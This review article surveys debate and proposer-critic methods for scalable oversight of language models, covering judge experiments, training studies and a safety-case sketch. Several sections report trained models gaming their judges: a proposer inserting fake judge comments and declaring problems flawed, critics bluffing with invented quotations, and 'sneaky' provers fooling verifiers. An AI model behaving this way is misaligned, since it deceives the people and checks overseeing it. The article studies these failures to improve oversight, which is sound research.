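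The researchers suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions rather than judge debates. If so, training the judge might help. The set-up may also have made debate look more effective than it is, because Gemini's developers had trained it to be honest, which may have made it a poor advocate for wrong answers. Models trained to win debates might not have that weakness.

A more recent experiment gives a worse result. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. They used two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. Each model defended its own answer for five turns, and two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, judged the debates. The table shows average accuracy.

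| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Most of debate's apparent 30-point gain in accuracy comes from narrowing the choice. The questions are difficult and multiple-choice, and the two models reduce the options to two, one of which is correct. A judge who then picked at random would score 50%. Always siding with the more accurate model of each pair would score 64.6%, which is better than any of the methods. The judges were also more accurate when they read the two cases separately than when the models could attack each other, so the exchange itself seems to have lowered accuracy. Debate beat separate arguments in only four of the 12 combinations of models, judge and question set.

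In disagreement resolution, Jiang and colleagues tell both models to look for the truth, find the point their disagreement depends on, and switch sides if persuaded. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then accepted their answer almost every time. Because the judge provided little oversight, the method is only as trustworthy as the models. The researchers acknowledge this by assuming that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. Debate is supposed to work without that assumption, but having an opponent doesn't help if the judge can't tell which model is right.

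Debate's disadvantage depended on the judge. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate led by 3.7 and 2.8 points with stronger ones.

Elasky and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that varied the gap more systematically. The study compared four games in which weaker systems oversee stronger ones, including debate and a search for backdoors in code. At a given gap in Elo rating, debate had the highest success rate, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger. Researchers can also create a gap in other ways, for example by giving only the debaters access to tools. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) includes experiments with tools and provides a software library for comparing oversight methods.

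### Assigned answers and the choice of baseline

Debate looks best when researchers compare it with a consultant who must defend a wrong answer half the time. A judge who believes every consultant would then score 50%. In open consultancy, where the consultant chooses its answer, the same judge would be right as often as the consultant is. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, Gemini Pro 1.5 chose correctly on 84% of the text questions with no hidden article, so this judge would score 84% on them without judging any better.

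That 84% would still be a poor basis for training, because the judge would reward every wrong answer the consultant gave. Separate rates for accepting right and wrong answers are more useful for training. Kenton and colleagues measured both rates using the sessions in which a model happened to defend the answer it would have chosen. In open consultancy, judges accepted wrong answers about as readily as right ones. With an opponent present, they rejected wrong answers much more often but accepted right ones somewhat less often. Their overall accuracy was no higher, and on the tasks with hidden articles it was lower.

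These results are fairly good news for debate as a source of rewards, even though average accuracy alone would suggest the opposite. However, the opponent in these debates always had to defend the other answer, and it always knew which one that was because there were only two. A critic of a pull request has no ready-made alternative to defend.

### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate on topics about which judges already have opinions, unlike stories they have never seen. People with mainstream and sceptical beliefs judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Those with mainstream beliefs gained most, up to 15.2 points on the COVID-19 claims. Sceptical judges who had started out wrong gained 4.7 points.

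Rahman and colleagues report that language models without an assigned persona judged about as well as people. After debates, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and people 70.1%. Models with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and could adapt to it, and 77.3% when they didn't.

Carro and colleagues recruited judges online and measured their opinions before and after each one read a debate or questioned a consultant. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debater and consultant. Some judges also discussed their verdicts with others. The five conditions produced 507 human judgments. By design, about half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

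The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% after (*p* = 0.028). Consultancy had no significant effect, with 51.3% of judges correct before and 48.8% after. The rise in the debate group overstates the benefit of debate, because that group happened to start well below chance. Guessing at random after reading would have brought those judges to 50%, which is about half of the improvement. Comparing the final scores is fairer, and there the debate group was about nine points above the consultancy group but only about eight points above chance.

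Taking confidence into account made the same judges' verdicts more accurate. Among people who were at least 85% confident after a debate, 75% were right, though only about a quarter of judgments met that threshold. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. For training, this suggests asking several people separately and giving less weight to uncertain verdicts.

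Results for model judges varied much more. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers gave them no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. Most of these models' training data probably included the facts, so a debate could add little information and might confuse them. Claude Sonnet 4 fell by about as much after consultancy as after debate, so it may be easily swayed by persuasive text in general.

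The researchers also instructed model judges to hold a false belief while remaining open to good arguments. The share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement declined from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's share rose from 4% to 20%. The two parts of the instruction partly conflict, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how each model interprets them.

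In other tests, panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judged each debate after a majority of the panel had been given either a true or a false belief. Larger panels were no more accurate. When the copies discussed a case, those in the minority with the right answer gave it up more often than those with the wrong answer corrected it (26% versus 18% in panels of three). Discussion improved accuracy only in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas. Averaging several votes from one judge model during training, as Kenton and colleagues did in 2026, reduces random variation but doesn't remove errors the copies share.

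The studies reach different conclusions about how strong a judge needs to be, partly because they measure strength differently. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the ability gap between judge and debaters is moderate, since the model closest to the debaters and the small open models all judged worse with debate. But human judges improved, even though the researchers presume that their gap was the largest. A judge's general ability may matter less than whether the judge can check a specific objection once someone has raised it. An ordinary reader may be able to do that for a 100-word argument about aviation, while a small model fails to do it in graduate-level physics.

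### A proposer with its own answer

In nearly all these experiments, the debaters have equal roles. The experiment by Elasky and colleagues comes closest to asymmetric debate. Their proposer writes a computer program or solves an abstract puzzle, and the critic reads the solution and says whether it agrees. They then debate for two rounds, and a weaker model from the same or a related family decides whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the full problem and solution throughout.

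*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics problems. The table gives the judge's macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions. A judge that accepted every puzzle solution from Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The last column gives the difference in ordinary accuracy between debate and open consultancy, in percentage points.

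| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 10.8 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.6 |
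| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 2.5 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 5.0 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 1.5 |

Debate's gain in accuracy over consultancy is statistically significant in five of the eight rows. For gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did just as well when it read the solution without any arguments (the "solution only" column), so debate only avoided the harm done by the consultant's arguments. Debate is clearly more accurate than the solution-only method in four rows, though in one of them by just 0.05 or so.

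For code and puzzles, the improvement came mostly from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three pairings that benefited, its rate of wrong acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rate of wrong rejections hardly changed. In training, the judge would therefore reward flawed work less often and still reward good work about as often. But the size of the improvement depends on the judge's instructions. Simplifying them reduced debate's macro-F1 lead on code from 14 points to 7 for the larger Qwen pair. Debate also kept a lead on code when a second independent consultant was added, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain its advantage.

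Elasky and colleagues propose that a judge benefits from a critic only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks what the critic says. The weaker gpt-oss judge did less checking when a critic was present. In a sample of its correct verdicts on code, it had worked through the problem itself in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. Among the judges that benefited, the rate in debates was at least 91%. The researchers treat these conditions as a hypothesis because the original study had only five pairings of models.

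Checking may protect the judge less than these rates suggest. On code, the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop is unavoidable because critics make their mistakes on hard problems. Even so, Elasky and colleagues conclude in their later post that the judge was probably rubber-stamping the critic's opinion. A judge that writes out its own working can still steer it towards a conclusion it has just read.

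A judge's trust in the critic is harmless as long as the critic is trying to be right. In these experiments the critic was free to agree and was not rewarded for rejections. A critic trained on 1 − *r*, or one that may only attack, would have a reason to mislead a judge who trusts it. One commenter said the protocol wasn't adversarial debate and sounded like "a scaffolded grader". The researchers agreed that it wasn't adversarial and said they wanted to test both this version and a zero-sum one under training.

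The same commenter worried that macro-F1 might favour debate automatically. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts 50% of them at random scores 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40. The researchers replied that their judges' acceptance rates were much closer, at 79% in debate and 86% in consultancy for the larger Qwen pair on code. Random judges with those rates would differ by only about 0.01. They also reported the accuracy gains shown in the table, which don't depend on macro-F1.

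Later turns rarely changed the verdicts. Where debate helped on code and puzzles, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from three turns over one. In the earlier worked example, the proposer's reply mattered because it exposed a false alarm. A critic with no incentive to raise false alarms leaves little for a reply to correct, so these results don't show that replies would be useless in training. But they provide no evidence for the extra power of longer debates predicted by complexity theory.

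### From accurate verdicts to honest models

When one debater defends the true answer and the other a false one, the honest debater's win rate equals the judge's accuracy. Showing that debate helps judges also requires comparing that accuracy with the accuracy of judges who see no debate. In such comparisons, debate has helped human judges in several experiments, but it has helped model judges mainly when they lacked information or had a clearly better critic.

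To find out whether truth is an advantage in itself, researchers have to compare the same debater on both sides. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues did this, and both found an advantage for the correct answer. But part of that advantage may come from the debater believing the answer it defends. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found such an effect on subjective questions, which have no correct answer. A model might therefore argue for a false belief just as well as for a true one. In asymmetric debate the proposer picks its own answer, so many of its errors will be answers it believes.

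The table shows what each study compared. None of them trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts.

| Study | Roles | Judge's accuracy compared with | Same debater tested on true and false sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Equal | Consultancy | No |
| Khan and colleagues | Equal | Judge alone, consultancy | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Equal; one side's own choice in some analyses | Judge alone, consultancy | Yes |
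| Rahman and colleagues | Equal | Consultancy | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Equal | Judge alone, separate arguments, disagreement resolution | No |
| Carro and colleagues | Equal | Judge's earlier answer, consultancy | No |
| Elasky and colleagues | Proposer and critic | Solution only, consultancy | No |

High accuracy also doesn't determine what a model would learn from training. Suppose two judges are each right in 88% of debates. One makes random mistakes, so on every question the true answer wins 88% of the time and earns the higher average reward. The other is always right on 88% of questions and always wrong on the rest, so training would teach the model false answers to the other 12%. Average accuracy can't distinguish these judges, but running many debates on each question could. In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues left the effects of debate on deception and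 scheming to future work.

None of these studies tested the version of debate that the LessWrong author proposes, in which the critic only attacks. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree, and in the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the opponent defended a rival answer. It is therefore still unknown how often a weak judge would reject correct work when a capable critic never concedes.

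## Training language models as proposers and critics

Once researchers train models on a judge's verdicts, the proposer's accuracy matters more than the judge's, because under the plan described on LessWrong they keep only the proposer. The source of the reward also matters, because experimenters who calculate it from known answers learn little about tasks whose answers nobody knows.

### Debaters with assigned answers

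In an early attempt at the AI company Anthropic, Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained debaters on two-answer questions from QuALITY, the set of long texts used in several of the studies above. Half the time, a debater had to defend the wrong answer. According to the LessWrong author, the project trained each debater only against the current version of the other, the arrangement that did worst in the noughts-and-crosses experiment.

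In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) report that their training significantly improved the judge's accuracy, while Anthropic's did not. Their debater, a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, could read the whole story, but their judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages that the debaters quoted.

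Before training, the judge agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants defended the right answer only half the time. The researchers first corrected this by fine-tuning the judge on people's verdicts from two of the earlier studies. The debater began by imitating transcripts of debates between people and between copies of GPT-4. It then learned from its own debates by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares two responses and makes the better one more likely. Here the responses were two speeches for the same side, and the better one left the judge more confident in that side. Standard DPO uses only which response is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, so a speech that swayed the judge a lot had more effect on the model than one that barely did.

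Training models to debate raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points (*p* < 10<sup>−6</sup>). Training a consultant to persuade the judge did not. When the judge read two consultants' cases side by side, one for each answer, most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy closed, so most of debate's benefit came from hearing both sides rather than from the rebuttals. But judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, which did not happen with the consultants.

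The researchers didn't use correct answers to compute the reward, but they did use them to set up the debates, since one of the two assigned answers was always right. Because the debaters never chose an answer, the experiment can't show whether training would have made them choose better.

### Seeing a flaw and stating it

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI started with the critic. In 2022 they trained language models to critique summaries by imitating human-written critiques. The models' critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. The researchers also found signs that even large models could recognise flaws that they did not mention in their critiques. Such a critic is of little use in a debate, because the judge can act only on what the critic writes.

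In 2024 McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used human feedback to train models to critique computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critique to a human reviewer's in 63% of cases. But the models also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. In both projects the researchers trained only the critic, so neither can show how such criticism affects a proposer.

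Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, also trained the model that writes the answers. In their game, a prover writes a solution to a maths problem, and a small model called the verifier predicts whether it is correct, without help from a critic. A "helpful" prover earns reward when the verifier accepts its correct solutions, and a "sneaky" prover when the verifier accepts its incorrect ones. The researchers trained the verifiers and both kinds of prover in repeated rounds.

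The helpful prover became more accurate, and the verifier became harder to fool. As training went on, people working under a time limit got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's. Both provers learned to satisfy the same verifier. They differed because the training algorithm used known answers to reward the helpful prover for correct solutions and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones. Without such answers, a developer who rewarded a prover for convincing the verifier could not tell which kind of prover would result.

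Making solutions easy to check can make them less accurate, because one model has to serve both aims. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) calls this loss a legibility tax and tries to avoid it by using two models. One solves the problem and stays fixed, while the other learns to translate the solution into a form that a verifier can check. In its experiments, solutions became easier to follow without losing accuracy, although the paper leaves a precise test with human readers to later work. Another possible reason for the tax, according to the paper, is that the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

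In asymmetric debate, a translator like this could write the certificate. But then the critic's attacks would improve only the certificates, because the model that finds the answers would no longer be learning.

### A critic whose claims someone checks

*RLAC* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, checks every objection so that the critic gains nothing from false alarms. The proposer writes a short biography or a computer program. The critic names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a date or an input that the program will mishandle. An external checker then looks the fact up in Wikipedia or tests the program on that input. If the fault is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the proposer gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

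Let *R*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if answer *x* meets requirement *y*, and 0 otherwise. A biography is fully correct if *R* is 1 for every claim in it, so that the lowest value of *R* is 1. The proposer's objective is therefore max<sub>*x*</sub> min<sub>*y*</sub> *R*(*x*, *y*). This is the two-turn objective from earlier, with a factual check in place of the judge's opinion. Of the training experiments, this one comes closest to the sigma-2P formula, in which the critic points to a fault and a quick, reliable procedure confirms it.

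The table gives results for eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. The reward model scores the whole text without checking any facts.

| Training method | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Share correct | Fact checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Check every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
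| Check the critic's choice | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

Training with a critic made the proposer slightly more accurate than exhaustive checking did, with less than a fifth as many checks. The effect on code was similar but smaller. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average score on nine benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 53.2, compared with 52.3 for a method that ran about 40 times as many test cases.

In the early rounds, the critic often flagged things that were trivial or not errors, and the share of correct claims fell from 65.3% to 64.1% before it began to rise. When the researchers replaced the fact-check results with random ones, training made a smaller four-billion-parameter model slightly worse (60.7% correct, down from 61.9%).

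They also tried a critic that did not learn. With the smaller model, training against this frozen critic led to the highest share of correct claims in the finished biographies, 82.5% compared with 81.7% for the trained critic, but the proposer achieved this by writing less. It made 17.8 correct claims per biography, down from 19.6 at the start, while the proposer that faced a trained critic made 21.6.

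By the end, the frozen critic was also hardly better at finding errors than random choice. About 19% of the claims it picked were false, compared with about 17.5% of all claims in those biographies. After 16 rounds, about 40% of the trained critic's picks were still false, roughly twice the rate for random choices.

*RLAC* shows that training against a critic can make a proposer more accurate when the critic's objections are easy to verify. It doesn't show what happens when the critic can persuade a judge to accept an objection, because its set-up doesn't require persuading anyone. The method would work for a claim about a birthday, but someone would have to weigh the arguments to assess a claim that a study's design is misleading.

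### Checking the critic's work

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) worked on mathematical proofs, which may have no final answer to check. They started with a verifier, a model that lists the faults in a proof and then scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal error. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs on the same scale. The verifier's reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s*′ was its score and *s* was the mathematician's.

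Under this reward, the verifier could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented a fault and missed the real one. To prevent this, the researchers trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the listed faults exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. A verifier that correctly scored a proof at 0 but made up the reason would now earn 0 instead of 1.

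The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for the proofs remained as accurate as before. This is good evidence that a developer can discourage invented faults, but the figures probably overstate the improvement because the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from it.

The verifier supplied the reward for the proposer, called the generator. The generator also had to assess its own proof, because Shao and colleagues had noticed that it tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The proof had a weight of 0.76 in the reward and the self-assessment had a weight of 0.24. A fatally flawed proof could still earn 0.24 if the generator reported the flaw, but it earned nothing if the generator rated the proof as perfect. The maximum reward of 1 required both a sound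 proof and an accurate self-assessment.

As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder to find, and the verifier needed new examples. The researchers produced these automatically by running the verifier many times on each proof and having the meta-verifier check the faults it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no faults in any analysis, the proof counted as correct. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the mathematicians entirely.

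The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, rather than the verifier. The results depended on an extensive search, in which the model wrote 64 proofs for each problem, analysed each one 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds.

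This is training with a judge alone, though the judge was trained very carefully. The verifier had no reason to reject good proofs, since it was rewarded for agreeing with experts. But it can miss flaws, which is the weakness that obfuscated arguments exploit. If it never finds the flaw in a proof, the automatic procedure labels the proof correct and then trains the verifier to accept similar proofs. In spot checks, the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but nobody could make those checks in fields without experts who can recognise a sound argument.

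### A critic in front of a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues ran the fullest test of asymmetric debate so far, because they trained a proposer and a critic using only a weaker model's verdicts. Their problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition with numerical answers. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was the judge and stayed fixed throughout. When the judge attempted the problems itself, it got about 67% right, which was slightly more than the proposer did at the start, but the proposer soon overtook it.

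To train both roles at once, the researchers picked one turn of each debate at random. They kept everything before that turn fixed, had the model write several versions of the turn, and continued the debate from each version to a verdict. They compared the verdicts to find the best version, and updated the model only on that turn. With one critique per debate, about half the examples trained the proposer and half the critic.

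The table gives the share of correct answers on problems kept out of training, measured at the best point of each run.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic added about two points, or 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate was better, but warn that this is too high because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also pooled only three runs without a critic and four with one.

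The comparison gives the judge-only method an advantage, because the researchers used the known answers to pick its best point in training, before the decline described earlier. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of training. This stability is the more important result for tasks that people can't check.

Kenton and colleagues also measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and around 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Like macro-F1, it does not reward a judge for accepting everything. The coefficient fell steadily during training without a critic, but held up for much longer with one.

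The judge-only proposer learned some crude tricks. It declared problems flawed, used authoritative language, and inserted fake comments attributed to the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Over training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The proposer that faced a critic did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

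Tricks like these also carry over to new problems. In a separate test where the researchers trained on a fifth of the data, proposers rewarded with known answers did noticeably worse on unfamiliar problems, but proposers rewarded by the judge lost much less of their reward. The researchers attribute this to the judge having the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Fooling the judge on a few problems may therefore be enough to teach a model to fool it on any problem.

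Two simpler remedies made things worse. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better sped up the reward hacking, and making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

### Spurious criticism

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, whichever prompt it had, because a rejection always increased its reward. It settled on two kinds of attack. The more successful was to point out steps that the proposer really had skipped or failed to justify. The other was to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers had to be real. These quibbles won some of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority.

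These habits did little damage because Kenton and colleagues had limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. After seeing what happened without a limit, they think a critic will normally learn to exploit the judge unless something prevents it. They also acknowledge that 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error.

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, a 2026 post by Wells, Velja and colleagues, reports a similar experiment in which the critic behaved worse. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer became more accurate at maths, but the critic learned to win with spurious critiques and reward hacking increased. The model, Qwen3-30B, could solve most of the problems before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Part of the improvement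 may therefore have come from learning to reason more briefly.

This is probably the experiment that the LessWrong author attributes to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The agenda describes debates about written solutions to maths problems, in which the experimenters, but not the judge, know the numerical answer. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post by a reviewer of the programme's winter 2026 projects, mentions a presentation by Wells and a colleague on the science of debate.

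A proposer can apparently improve even when its critic makes false criticisms, as long as right answers still score higher than wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues instructed a critic to mislead a weakened judge. Throughout training, the critic pointed to arithmetic errors that didn't exist and the judge accepted these claims, but the proposer's best accuracy was about the same as with an ordinary critic.

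The researchers also instructed proposers to give wrong answers. At first the proposers obeyed, and one wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. With training, they stopped following the instruction and reached about the same best accuracy as usual. The researchers consider this a mild test, because ignoring a prompt is probably easier than unlearning a habit acquired in training.

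### Adding a reply

The researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. They compared a solution alone, a solution with one critique, and a solution with a critique and a reply from the proposer. These correspond to NP, sigma-2P and sigma-3P.

Under the weakened judge, a critique made the verdicts more reliable and the proposer more accurate, and adding a reply improved both further. With the reply, the proposer was nearly as accurate as when it trained under the normal judge with only a critique. Under the normal judge, adding a reply made no difference.

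The transcripts suggest why. When the critic had the last word in front of the weakened judge, it relied on bluffs. It made up quotations from the solution or claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, often in bold type or capitals, and this easily swayed the judge. Once the proposer could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. This fits the earlier worked example, though the replies weren't a good example of honest debate either, because the proposer also began using capitals and making accusations.

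This is the best evidence so far that longer debates help in training. By contrast, later turns rarely changed a verdict in the results without training. The evidence covers only one kind of task and one way of weakening a judge.

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, found something similar without changing any weights. As a stand-in for training, they had strong models write many versions of a turn and kept the one that scored best. This selection made the proposer's answers more accurate on programming problems, abstract puzzles and formal proofs. In some settings it also began to favour answers that merely suited the judge, but extra rounds of debate reduced the problem.

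### Critics that stop improving

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs to learn. Gould and colleagues found that selecting the best critiques as well as the best proposals gave no measurable improvement over selecting the best proposals alone. Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where training against a frozen critic did no better than training with no critic.

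The difference may come from the method, since selection gives the proposer no chance to adapt to its critic. In *RLAC*, the frozen critic worked well on code at first, with 42.3% of its test cases exposing a real error. Three rounds later the rate was 33.9%, because the proposer had learned to avoid the faults this critic tested for. The trained critic's rate stayed above 39%. A short experiment, or one without training, would probably miss the frozen critic's decline.

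A critic that learns may still stop improving early in training. Kenton and colleagues played each version of the proposer and critic against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. The proposer kept improving until about 40% of the way through training, but the critic stopped after roughly 25%. They saw no clear sign of the cycle described earlier, in which honest debaters go back to lying. In Guan and Hou's prover-estimator experiment, which used much smaller models, the critic barely improved.

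To find out what was limiting the critic, Kenton and colleagues trained it against a fixed proposer, using known answers. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for labelling each solution correct or incorrect, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right label. So it could learn to recognise wrong answers but had trouble getting the judge to agree. This resembles the gap that Saunders and colleagues found, except that the problem here may be the judge, which could be too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too unlikely to change its initial verdict.

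If so, better critics alone won't bring the proposer up to the level it reaches with known answers. A developer would also need a judge that changes its mind when the critic has a good argument, but such a judge would also be easier to persuade with a bad argument.

### How close the experiments come to the proposal

The table places the experiments according to what the judge or checker reads before the proposer receives its reward.

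| Experiment | Exchange | Known answers used in training | Proposer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Two debaters, two rounds | Yes, to choose the two sides | Not measured |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Solution only | Yes | Rose |
| Shao and colleagues | Proof only | Expert scores, for the verifier | High when experts graded it |
| *RLAC* | One critique | Yes, to check the critic's point | Rose |
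| Kenton and colleagues, no critic | Solution only | No | Rose, then fell |
| Kenton and colleagues, critic | One critique | No | Rose and stayed up |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | Critique and reply | No | Higher than with one critique |

In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, as in the LessWrong proposal, only the proposer gives an answer, the critic's reward makes it an attacker regardless of its prompt, and the main measure is the proposer's accuracy on its own. But the experiment does not include the proposal's four-turn version, in which the critic answers the proposer's reply. Bluffs misled the weakened judge whenever the critic spoke last, so adding this turn could undo some of what the reply achieved.

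Kenton and colleagues also told the judge to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the solution supported it. If the critic shows that one step is wrong, the answer may still be right, and the judge has to solve the problem to find out. This makes it much less useful for the critic to narrow the dispute to one line. A judge deciding whether the solution supports the answer could reject any solution with a wrong step, though it would also reject some correct answers.

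Mathematics is also a convenient subject because a false step contradicts something the judge can work out. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be much harder to recognise when the judge has no such check, and they name open-ended research and long records of a coding agent's work as tasks that need testing. Carro and colleagues also consider the exploitation of judges an unsolved problem for debate training.

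The LessWrong author also anticipates this problem, and gives the example of a critic that is believed every time it says the proposer's plan will cause human extinction. The author proposes to keep training the judge, which is possible only on tasks with known answers and might make the whole process less stable. Shao and colleagues retrained their verifier as the proofs got harder, but it faced no opponent that benefited from misleading it.

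The author also suggests an experiment on software. The proposer would solve competitive programming problems and explain its solutions, and the critic would look for faults with access to all the proposer's output and commands. With both a partial and a full set of test cases, the experimenters could tell a real solution from one that only passes the partial set. The code experiment in *RLAC* is the closest so far, but a computer runs the critic's test in that experiment, so no judge has to decide whether to believe the proposer or the critic.

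## From a good reward to an aligned model

Even if debate worked as intended and always rewarded the proposer more for a right answer than a wrong one, developers wouldn't know what kind of model this good reward produces. A model that aims to be truthful and a model that aims to look truthful while people are checking could give the same answers throughout training. Inner alignment is the problem of making a model's learned aims match the reward used to train it. Irving and colleagues say that debate does not solve robustness problems, such as handling unfamiliar situations, and they expect developers to need other methods too.

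In 2025 Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), worked out what those other methods would have to achieve. They sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. They don't think current techniques could support a strong safety case, and they used the sketch to find the gaps.

### Four claims a developer would have to defend

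The sketch concerns an AI company that uses a language model for its own research. The model works as an agent in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, on a question that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. To show that this is safe, they would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the proposer and critic close to a global equilibrium of the debate game.
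2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction *ε* of cases.
3. The error rate stays below *ε* while the company uses the agent.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

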